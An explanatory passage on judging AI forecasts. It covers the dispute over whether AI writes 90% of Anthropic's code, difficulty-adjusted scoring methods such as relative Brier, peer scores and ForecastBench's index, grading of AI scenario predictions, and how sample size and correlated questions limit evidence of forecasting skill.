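About a month later, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It took what it called the charitable view, that Amodei meant code at Anthropic, but still judged the prediction false. It counted lines that Anthropic had merged, meaning added to a shared codebase that colleagues might use. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but then said this applied to many teams, "not uniformly".

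| Whose code | What counts | Estimated AI share, autumn 2025 | Was Amodei right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | All code | About 40% | No |
| Everyone's | Code in finished products | 20–25% | No |
| Anthropic's | Merged lines | About 50% | No |
| Anthropic's | Any useful code, including scripts run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Perhaps |
| A minority of Anthropic's teams | Merged lines | About 90% | Roughly |

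A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei* doubted that restricting the claim to Anthropic was charitable. AI might write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work, because much of that code follows familiar patterns. But Anthropic has unusually good access to its own product and extra reasons to use it.

Anthropic's later figures also depend on how the code is counted. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding tool, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of his company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share for May at "more than 80%". According to a footnote, company leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the May figure counts only merged lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The May figure probably understates AI's share, because the tracing has gaps and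 other software automatically generated some of the lines not traced to Claude.

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) takes its headline figure from that prospectus. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the amended version, which says that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged lines, Anthropic had passed 90% by September 2026, 18 months after Amodei's prediction. He would then have been right about the trend in Anthropic's code, but up to a year late.

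Even an undisputed 90% share of code wouldn't mean that AI had taken over 90% of programmers' work. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), which judges the prediction a year later, argues that AI now produces a lot of software that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as much as before and AI writes ten times that amount, AI's share is 91%. At Anthropic, code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, so engineers could have typed as much as they did in 2024 and still written only about 2% of the total.

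Redwood Research also tried to measure how wrong Amodei was. It read his forecast as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and guessed that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by assigning twice the probability to what happened. Amodei's implied probability of a miss was 35%, so the guess implies that Redwood Research would have given a miss slightly more than 70%. On those numbers, the Brier scores would be about 0.42 for Amodei and 0.09 for Redwood Research. But Redwood Research chose its own probability after the deadline, and inferred Amodei's from a range of months.

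Comparing Amodei's forecast with a forecast of no change requires fewer guesses. Anthropic puts Claude's share of its merged code in the low single digits before February 2025. If the share was 3%, and Redwood Research's estimate of 50% is about right for that autumn, the no-change forecast was off by 47 percentage points and Amodei's by 40. Both were badly wrong, and Amodei's was only slightly better on this measure.

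## Can a score be corrected for difficulty?

Two forecasters' scores are hard to compare if they answered different questions, even when everyone agrees on which predictions came true. In an invented example, three questions (one easy, one middling and one hard) each have a crowd forecast. Forecaster A answered the first two, and forecaster B answered the last two.

| Brier score | Crowd | A | B |
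|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.02 | 0.02 | – |
| Middling question | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Hard question | 0.25 | – | 0.20 |
| Forecaster's average | | 0.055 | 0.140 |
| Crowd's average on the same questions | | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Forecaster minus crowd | | −0.005 | −0.035 |

A has a much better average, but B beat the crowd by a margin seven times as large. Several methods can correct for difficulty, and they differ mainly in how much data they need about other people's forecasts.

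### Comparing people on the same question

The bottom row of the table is a relative Brier score, the forecaster's score minus the crowd's, so a negative number means the forecaster did better. If an event's true probability is $q$, the forecaster says $p$ and the crowd says $m$, the expected difference is

$$\bigl[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\bigr] - \bigl[(m-q)^2 + q(1-q)\bigr] = (p-q)^2 - (m-q)^2.$$

The term $q(1-q)$, which measures the question's difficulty, cancels, so the relative score compares the forecaster's distance from the truth with the crowd's. The score is still proper, because forecasters can't change the crowd's score by misstating their own beliefs.

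Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used this score to test whether people's written reasons predict their accuracy. They had more than 55,000 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people, so someone who answered late got little credit for news that came out after the question opened.

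The correction removes the effect of luck less completely than the effect of difficulty. On the hard question, B gave a probability of about 55% to what happened, and the crowd gave 50%. If the event had gone the other way, B would have scored 0.31 against the crowd's 0.25 and ranked behind both the crowd and A.

A standardised score also adjusts for how much forecasters differed, usually by subtracting the average score on a question and dividing by the standard deviation of everyone's scores on it. This stops a few questions with widely scattered scores from dominating the result, but it can reward exaggeration. If half of a large crowd says 5% and half says 15%, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does, so an error counts for only a ninth as much when the event happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would get the best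 expected standardised score by saying about 1%.

Metaculus uses a peer score, which is based on the logarithmic score. If $p$ is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and $p_1,\dots,p_N$ are the probabilities that the $N$ other forecasters gave to it, then

$$\text{peer score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\ln p - \ln p_i\bigr) = 100\,\bigl(\ln p - \ln \mathrm{GM}\bigr),$$

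where GM is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities. Higher is better. If the crowd forecast in the example stands in for the geometric mean, A's peer score averages about 1 and B's about 7.

The peer scores on each question add up to zero. Metaculus tournaments rank people by the sum of their peer scores and count an unanswered question as 0. Someone who expects to do better than the others therefore gains by answering, however uncertain the event is. This removes much of the incentive to avoid hard questions.

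A positive peer score shows only that someone did better than the other participants did on average. The crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so it has a positive peer score too. Metaculus used to compare people with that median directly. Most people got negative scores, which Metaculus says many found demoralising.

### Linking people who answered different questions

Forecasters who never answered the same question can still be compared if other people's answers link them. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, does this. Every two weeks it sets 500 questions, half from forecasting sites and prediction markets and half generated from data series such as share prices. Its human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. As Bastani, Kučinskas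 and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, answered none of the questions the superforecasters did.

The organisers introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to compare such forecasters. For questions generated from data series, they use a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats forecaster $i$'s squared error on question $j$ as

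$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how badly the forecaster generally does, $\gamma_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the other two leave unexplained. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the forecasts at once, choosing the values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ that leave the smallest squared errors.
2. For market questions, skip the model and use the market's own squared error on the day forecasts were due, $\gamma_j = (m_j - y_j)^2$, where $m_j$ is the price and $y_j$ the outcome.
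3. Subtract each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score and add back the average difficulty: $b_{ij} - \gamma_j + \bar\gamma$.
4. Average the results for the two kinds of question separately, and then take the average of those two figures.

With only A and B in the data, the fixed-effects model compares them on the one question both answered, the middling one, where B did better by 0.01. It therefore estimates B's general advantage at 0.01 and attributes the rest of the gap in their averages to the questions. Adding the crowd as a third forecaster who answered everything raises the estimate to about 0.023. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters works the same way, but runs through a series of other AI models whose questions overlap.

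The method for market questions needs only the crowd's scores, which average 0.123 over the three questions. A's adjusted score is −0.005 + 0.123 = 0.118, and B's is 0.088, so B is ahead by 0.03.

This kind of correction can matter a great deal. In Kevin Murphy's tests of AI forecasters, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute checked its method on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

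In March 2026 the leaderboard replaced the adjusted Brier score with an adjusted Brier Index:

$$\text{index} = 100\times\Bigl(1 - \sqrt{\text{average adjusted Brier score}}\Bigr)$$

If the average is negative, the formula uses zero instead. The difficulty adjustment is the same as before, but higher is now better. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. A's index is 65.6 and B's is 70.3. Kučinskas and colleagues described the index as strictly proper when they introduced it. But a reader pointed out that with a single question it measures absolute error, which rewards extreme answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows.

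The new scale makes it harder to compare scores from different dates. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their questions had not become harder. The index fell because newer questions, which they never saw, had raised the average difficulty $\bar\gamma$. In the three-question example, adding a fourth question that neither A nor B answered, with a crowd score of 0.25, would lower A's index to 61.3 and B's to 65.4.

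The index also doesn't show what the crowd would have scored. Copying the crowd on all three original questions gives 64.9, only 0.7 points below A's 65.6. ForecastBench shows its entrants a market price for each market question. Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 in August, and that three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better.

A more serious problem is that subtracting the market's whole score can overcorrect. Dominus found that when the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average entrant's was only about 0.067 higher, so entrants tended to look better against the market on questions where its error was high. If a reviewer subtracts only 67% of the crowd's score, A beats B, 0.015 to 0.022. That percentage may be wrong for A and B, because it comes mostly from entrants that did worse than the market, and the pattern is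 weaker among strong forecasters. But B keeps the lead only if the reviewer subtracts more than about 74%.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores were a snapshot from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute had itself warned that extrapolating from those scores grows less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Having people and AI systems answer the same questions is clearly better than statistically linking their scores on different ones. Murphy compares systems only on questions they share, which requires no estimate of difficulty but would leave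 only one question for comparing A and B.

Exam designers face the same problem when students take different exams. *An IRT forecasting model* adapts their solution to estimate each forecaster's expertise, each event's difficulty, and how well each event separates good forecasters from bad ones. This again requires answers from many people.

### The score a forecaster's own probabilities imply

Most people who review their own predictions have no crowd forecasts to compare them with. A post in the Metaculus Journal suggests comparing their actual Brier score with their self-implied score, which is the score they should have expected if their probabilities were right. The expected score for a forecast of $p$ is then $p(1-p)$, so the self-implied score is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all their forecasts.

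For the forecaster with ten AI questions, the self-implied score is (8 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.24)/10 = 0.12, twice the actual 0.06. This looks like underconfidence but could easily be luck. Even if 10% was the right probability for each of the eight unlikely events, there was about a 43% chance that none would happen. For Matthew Yglesias's 50 predictions at 80%, the self-implied score is 0.16, well below his actual score of at least 0.22, so the test detects his overconfidence.

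If the true probability is $q$, the expected gap between the actual and self-implied scores is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q) - p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p).$$

The gap is zero when $p=q$, as it should be, but also when $p$ is 50%. Someone who answers 50% to every question therefore passes the test whatever $q$ is. The average gap can also be small because overconfidence on some questions offsets underconfidence on others.

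Passing the test doesn't require insight either. In the conclave example, the forecaster who gave every cardinal 1% passes perfectly, with a self-implied score and an actual score of 0.0099. The better-informed forecaster's scores match less closely, at 0.0092 self-implied and 0.0085 actual.

The self-implied score is still worth publishing because it gives a rough idea of how hard the questions looked to the forecaster. The Metaculus Journal post gives the example of a Brier score of 0.085, which even an ideal forecaster would get only if the events had chances of around 9% or 91%. If the actual and self-implied scores are both low, readers have reason to suspect that the questions were easy.

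### Rating difficulty by hand

Essays and scenarios often have no crowd forecast or probabilities, so a grader has to judge how difficult each prediction was. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted people who weren't famous merely for having been right.

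Arb Research gave each prediction 2 points for correctness if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. It rated difficulty from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Most people knew it already |
| 2 | Most experts expected it |
| 3 | Uncertain, but in line with existing trends |
| 4 | Ahead of the trend, or unusually specific |
| 5 | Foresight without any trend as a guide |

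Multiplying the two marks gives a "smartness" score from 0 to 10.

Jonny Spicer used this scale in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* to grade the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in 2021. Spicer went through the years 2022 to 2024 and noted anything that could reasonably count as a prediction, including "The hype is building". Spicer graded the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition with an occasional quick search, and changed several marks after showing the first version to the forecaster Eli Lifland.

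| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Average correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The last column and the bottom row are calculated from Spicer's yearly counts. His printed totals are 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, but he gives the overall total as 35. He also reports an average correctness of 1.43, which doesn't match either set of totals. These errors don't change the overall findings that more than half of the predictions were right and that accuracy fell for predictions further into the future.

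Spicer was most impressed by three of Kokotajlo's predictions: that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within about a year, that models in 2024 would not be substantially bigger than the year before, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Spicer considered two others among the worst: that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users, and that many new factories would ease the chip shortage. Spicer's impression was that Kokotajlo predicted technology better than its effects on society, and that he underestimated what AI would be able to do.

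Kokotajlo's predictions averaged 3.37 for smartness. Asimov's averaged 2.50 for smartness and 0.82 for correctness, but Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead and Kokotajlo only one to three. Dividing smartness by correctness gives the average difficulty of the predictions that earned points, which is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. Kokotajlo therefore scored higher because he was right more often, even though Asimov's successful predictions were rated as more difficult on average.

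Multiplying the marks is a doubtful way to combine them. A near miss with a difficulty of 5 scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a correct prediction with a difficulty of 2 scores only 2 × 2 = 4, so a vague prediction can beat an accurate statement of what experts expected. Yet someone who only repeated expert consensus, and was always right, would average 4 and beat both Kokotajlo and Asimov. Publishing the share of correct predictions at each level of difficulty would be more informative.

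Hindsight makes the difficulty ratings even less certain. A grader has to judge how surprising a prediction was in 2021 while knowing what happened. Some correct predictions may look obvious now, and others may look prescient because few people remember that experts were already discussing them. If Spicer had rated the 19 correct predictions one level easier, the average smartness score would have fallen by about 1.1, to below Asimov's, and one level harder would have raised it by the same amount.

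Graders also disagree, even when they use the same scale. Spicer had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023, without web access. Its marks differed from his by an average of 0.75 for correctness, on a scale with a range of only 2, and by an average of 0.83 for difficulty. Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* describes an earlier trial on an article by Asimov, in which a language model gave the same correctness mark as Arb Research on 7 of 10 matched predictions. Spicer left out difficulty because he expected it to be trickier to rate.

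Authors could avoid much of this problem by asking a few knowledgeable people to rate the difficulty of their predictions on the day of publication. For an old essay, a reviewer could have one person rate the difficulty of the predictions using documents from the time, and another grade the outcomes. The first person would still know roughly how AI had developed, but would have to justify each rating from what people had written before the event.

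### What no correction repairs

None of these methods can turn a poorly informed crowd into a good standard. In the formula for the relative score, the crowd's own error, $(m-q)^2$, counts in the forecaster's favour. If an event has a 70% chance and the crowd says 20%, someone who knows nothing and says 50% should expect to beat the crowd by 0.21. The AI researchers whose median estimate for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054 would have been a poorly informed crowd of this kind.

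Correcting for difficulty also can't show how a forecaster would have done on questions they chose to skip. A forecaster might beat the crowd by 0.04 on questions about computer chips but only match it on an equal number about AI policy. Answering only the chip questions would give a relative score of −0.04, while answering both sets would give −0.02. ForecastBench limits this problem by requiring AI entrants to answer at least 95% of the questions and filling any gaps with a forecast of 50%, but personal reviews seldom have such a rule.

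A correction also can't reveal that someone left out a bad result after the event. If the hard question had gone against B, and B had quietly dropped it from the review, only the middling question would remain, and B's relative score would be −0.02, still better than A's −0.005.

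## How many questions does it take to show skill?

A review that covers too few questions can end up measuring mostly luck, even if it has a suitable baseline, fair grading and a correction for difficulty. This problem was central to a 2023 dispute over whether Metaculus's forecasts about AI were any better than chance.

### The dispute over Metaculus's AI record

In March 2023 Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked up Metaculus's scores on its public track-record page. The community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, had a Brier score of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on those in the category "artificial intelligence". Grilo considered that close to random, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. About 37% of the AI questions in his sample had resolved yes, so always forecasting that share would have scored 0.232, slightly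 better than the community. A second forecast, the Metaculus prediction, gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. It did much better, with a score of 0.168.

Metaculus replied in May in a post by Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. They objected that the 0.237 came from a small subset of the site's AI questions. They counted 64 yes/no questions and 88 questions about quantities across four AI categories. On the yes/no questions, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction scored 0.182.

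They also denied that a score of 0.207 was similar to a coin flip. Someone who knows that an event has a 30% chance should expect to score 0.21, so even an ideal forecaster can expect to beat 0.207 only if enough of the events are fairly likely or fairly unlikely. To see what score to expect on these questions, they treated the community's average forecast on each one as the true probability, drew a random yes or no for each of the 64, calculated the Brier score, and repeated this many times. The simulated crowd was perfectly calibrated by construction, yet it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

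A score of 0.207 is therefore unremarkable for a well-calibrated crowd on these questions. But the simulation assumes the forecasts are right, so it can't show that they beat a coin flip. Showing that requires knowing how far luck can move an average over 64 questions.

### How far luck moves a score

Suppose a forecaster says 80% and is right to, because such events do happen 80% of the time. Each question then scores 0.04 with probability 80% and 0.64 with probability 20%. The average is 0.16 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is 0.24. For a calibrated forecast of $p$ in general, it is

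$$\text{SD of one Brier score} = |1-2p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Averaging over $N$ independent questions divides the standard deviation of a single question's score by $\sqrt N$. The result is the standard error, the typical gap between a forecaster's published score and their long-run average.

| Stated probability | Expected score | SD of one score | Standard error, 10 questions | Standard error, 64 questions |
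|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With ten questions at 80%, the forecaster's expected lead over a coin flip is 0.09, barely more than one standard error. This well-calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of scoring worse than the coin flip's 0.25, which happens if four or more of the events fail to occur. Someone who says 80% about events that are even bets has a 17% chance of scoring better than 0.25. With 64 questions, each of these misleading results has a probability of about 1% or less.

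The Metaculus community led the coin flip by 0.043 on its 64 questions. That lead is about 1.4 standard errors if its forecasts were typically near 80% or 20%, and about 1.9 if they were closer to 70% or 30%. Either way, the evidence favours the community but is not conclusive. With forecasts of 80% or 20%, a lead of that size would need about 125 independent questions to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Against a constant forecast of 37%, the community's lead would be only about one standard error. The Metaculus prediction's lead of 0.068 over the coin flip is more than two standard errors, so "near chance" was an unfair description of that forecast.

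The questions about quantities gave stronger evidence of Metaculus's skill. Mühlbacher and colleagues scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which turns a forecast of a number into many yes/no forecasts (will it be below 10? below 11?) and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096 and the Metaculus prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over each question's range. By redrawing sets of questions at random from the originals, they estimated a less than 0.1% chance that Metaculus would do as badly as the even spread. An even spread is a weak baseline, though, because the range can include values that nobody thinks likely.

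### Laplace's rule as a baseline

Between those two posts, Grilo had tested the site against a baseline that used only what was known when each question opened. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be a yes from the $s$ yeses among the $n$ cases so far:

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the record. With no past cases, the rule gives 50%. After eight cases that were all no, it gives 10%. It never reaches 0% or 100%.

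In *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, Grilo (2023) counted, for each yes/no question, the already resolved questions that shared at least one category with it. He put those counts into the formula and kept the resulting forecast unchanged until the question closed. He took Metaculus's own scores from its track-record page, so they cover somewhat more questions.

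| Questions | Laplace's rule | Community | Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.247 (1,372 questions) | 0.127 (1,735) | 0.122 (1,735) |
| Any AI category | 0.248 (56) | 0.210 (64) | 0.160 (64) |
| "Artificial intelligence" only | 0.271 (35) | 0.234 (46) | 0.175 (46) |
| "AI Milestones" only | 0.200 (7) | 0.219 (7) | 0.091 (7) |

Both of the site's forecasts beat the rule on AI, but the rule was easy to beat because it did no better than a coin flip. Grilo also tried a version in which the forecast moved steadily towards 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer, as the closing date approached. It did even worse, scoring 0.285 on AI.

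Laplace's rule did worse than a constant forecast could have. Only 34% of the 1,372 questions resolved yes, and someone who always said 34% would have scored 0.224. One possible reason for the difference is that questions with deadlines can usually resolve early only as yes, so the questions that had already resolved would have included a disproportionate share of yeses.

The figures also help explain why the two sides in the dispute reported different scores. The community's score was 0.234 on the 46 questions in the narrow category and 0.210 on all 64, so it must have averaged about 0.15 on the other 18. With samples this small, luck could easily produce a gap that large. Laplace's rule beat the community on the seven "AI Milestones" questions, but seven questions are too few to show that it is the better method.

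Samples are even smaller for forecasts made long before a question resolves. Grilo scored the community's AI forecasts from a year before resolution and got a Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than always guessing 50%, but he had only 13 questions at that range and one at three years.

### The tournament with 69 resolved questions

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with cash prizes and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Javier Prieto, who analysed the results for Open Philanthropy, found that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

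Prieto used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range gets 0. The Metaculus prediction averaged 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance, and suggested that the questions might have been inherently harder or that forecasters might have put less effort into them.

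The 70% is better than it looks. A perfect forecast for the total of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because it gives a higher probability than the even spread only to totals from 5 to 9. The comparison with 2.17 is also unfair, because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for the site.

A narrow lead can still be statistically clear. Half of the 69 scores lay between −0.165 and 1.502. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 1.2 and the standard error of their average was about 0.15, so the average of 0.701 was more than four standard errors above zero. An earlier, smaller set of AI questions on Metaculus averaged 1.766, but only 11 of them were about quantities, and the forecasters were a selected group of top users and AI safety experts.

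### One fast year moves many answers

All these standard errors, like the Metaculus simulation, assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI seldom are. The same few companies train the leading models on the same kinds of chips, and a better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within months. Epoch AI notes that results on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

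Prieto's results fit this picture. He found no overall bias towards predicting too much or too little progress, but the forecasts tended to be too low for benchmarks and too high for hardware and numbers of papers. He later attributed the biggest hardware misses to a jump in graphics chip prices, which he put down to pandemic supply disruption and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

A more dramatic example comes from a 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to its gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If these four events were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. If they all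 had a single cause, such as faster progress in general, it could be as high as 2.3%. The superforecasters were wrong about AI in either case, but a reviewer who counts four separate failures exaggerates the evidence against them.

A standard formula adjusts for this. If the scores on any two of $N$ questions have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is about as reliable as one from

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

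independent questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests in which many prompts are variations on a few templates. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, such a test has about 29% of the information that its size suggests.

Ten questions about AI with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about two, independent questions. For a forecaster who is 80% confident in each answer, this raises the standard error of the Brier score from 0.08 to 0.18, twice the expected lead over a coin flip. Nobody has measured the correlation for most lists of AI predictions, and 0.5 may be too high for a varied list, but small correlations also matter when there are many questions. At a correlation of 0.05, the 64 Metaculus questions count as about 15, and the community's lead of 0.043 is less than one standard error. At 0.1, Prieto's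 69 questions count as about nine, and his average is 1.7 standard errors above zero instead of more than four.

Adding questions about the same year soon adds little, because the effective number of questions can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is two when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5. At that correlation, a hundred questions about one year would count as slightly less than two independent questions, while ten questions about each of two unrelated years would count as 3.6. Successive years of AI progress are related, but a second year still adds much more than further questions about the first.

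### Reading a single year's review

Ajeya Cotra's review of her 2025 forecasts, on Planned Obsolescence, covers eleven questions, of which ten resolved. She correctly found that she had been too optimistic about benchmarks and too pessimistic about revenue. This is weak evidence of a lasting habit, because the five benchmark questions may amount to only one or two independent ones, and only one question was about revenue. Her 2026 forecasts for AI's time horizon and for FrontierMath both look too low, so anyone who had lowered her benchmark forecasts to correct for 2025 would have made them worse.

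Short lists are noisy even when the outcomes are independent. If a forecaster gives five tasks an 80% chance each, as Cotra did for 2026, and those chances are exactly right, three or fewer tasks will still succeed 26% of the time. Correlation makes extreme results much more common. In one standard model with a correlation of 0.5, the chance of all five succeeding rises from 33% to 61%, and the chance of all five failing rises from 0.03% to about 6%. Either result may therefore reflect a single correct or incorrect judgement about how fast AI would progress that year.

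A forecaster can reduce this problem by including both tasks she expects AI to do and tasks she expects it not to do. Cotra also listed five harder tasks at 20%, so a year of fast progress that improves her score on the easier list worsens it on the harder one. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.5 within each list and 0.2 across lists, her Brier score over all ten tasks is about as reliable as a score from five independent questions. If she had put all ten at 80%, it would be about as reliable as a score from two.

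### Comparing two forecasters

Two people who answer the same questions share much of their luck, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score alone. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, gives the example of two models whose scores differ by the same small amount on every question. The better model is then clear, no matter how much both scores vary from question to question. The paper's statistical tests assume that questions are independent. It notes that this may overstate confidence in its results, but suggests that the variety of its topics reduces the problem somewhat. A list restricted to AI questions is less varied, so the problem is likely to be greater there.

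*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a simple bound on how much luck affects the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores. If their probabilities have a root-mean-square difference of $\delta$ over $N$ independent questions, the standard deviation of the gap due to luck is at most $\delta/\sqrt N$. For probabilities that differ by about 0.1 over 100 questions, that is 0.01, so a gap has to exceed 0.02 (two standard deviations) to be convincing.

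Skill adds surprisingly little to the gap. If one forecaster knows every true probability and the other is off by $\delta$, the expected gap is only $\delta^2$. Setting it equal to two standard deviations gives

$$\delta^2 = \frac{2\delta}{\sqrt N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{4}{\delta^2}.$$

When events are close to even odds, it takes 400 questions to distinguish a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 0.1 from one with perfect knowledge of the odds, and 100 questions if the error is 0.2. With ten questions, the error would have to be about 0.63. More lopsided events need somewhat fewer questions. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who is off by 0.1 has a 16% chance of beating perfect knowledge over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. He won his department's 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concludes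 that he was probably lucky.

Finishing first in a large field can be even weaker evidence of skill. Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat one with a typical error of 15 points about 78% of the time. But when he entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers and so had nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the right direction on most questions. The effect is weaker when even the best forecasters make sizeable errors, as they surely do about AI. Aldous also assumes that contestants' errors are independent.

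Contestants can also win by luck when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of political and economic questions about 2025 that all depend on the 2024 US election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well or very badly, and if enough people enter, someone who guessed right will probably come top. Forecasters could do the same on AI questions by treating a year of fast or slow progress as certain. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different dates, so that no single event decides every result.

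Adding respondents doesn't make up for having too few questions. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the five benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Even a significant result would have shown only which group did better on those five benchmarks in that year.

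A larger test between people and machines was also inconclusive. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten AI systems by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions from early 2026. That lead is equivalent to giving about 1% more probability to what happened (50.6% instead of 50%, for example). The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the AI systems. It would take roughly 850 such questions to show that a 1.25-point lead was real. A year earlier, there was little doubt that the professionals were better, as they led by 20 points with an interval from about 11 to 29.

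Confidence intervals like these would be at least as useful in personal reviews, but *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) finds that even researchers usually leave them out when they compare forecasts. When two people answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference in their average scores is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences in squared error, divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the questions share causes, the reviewer should use the effective number of questions instead and state the correlation they assumed.

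## Which predictions about AI timelines get counted?

One forecaster rarely makes enough independent predictions about AI in a year to demonstrate much skill, so some people collect predictions from many forecasters. These collections can still misrepresent how well people forecast AI, because collectors are much more likely to find and grade some kinds of predictions than others.

### Jessica Taylor's yearly lists

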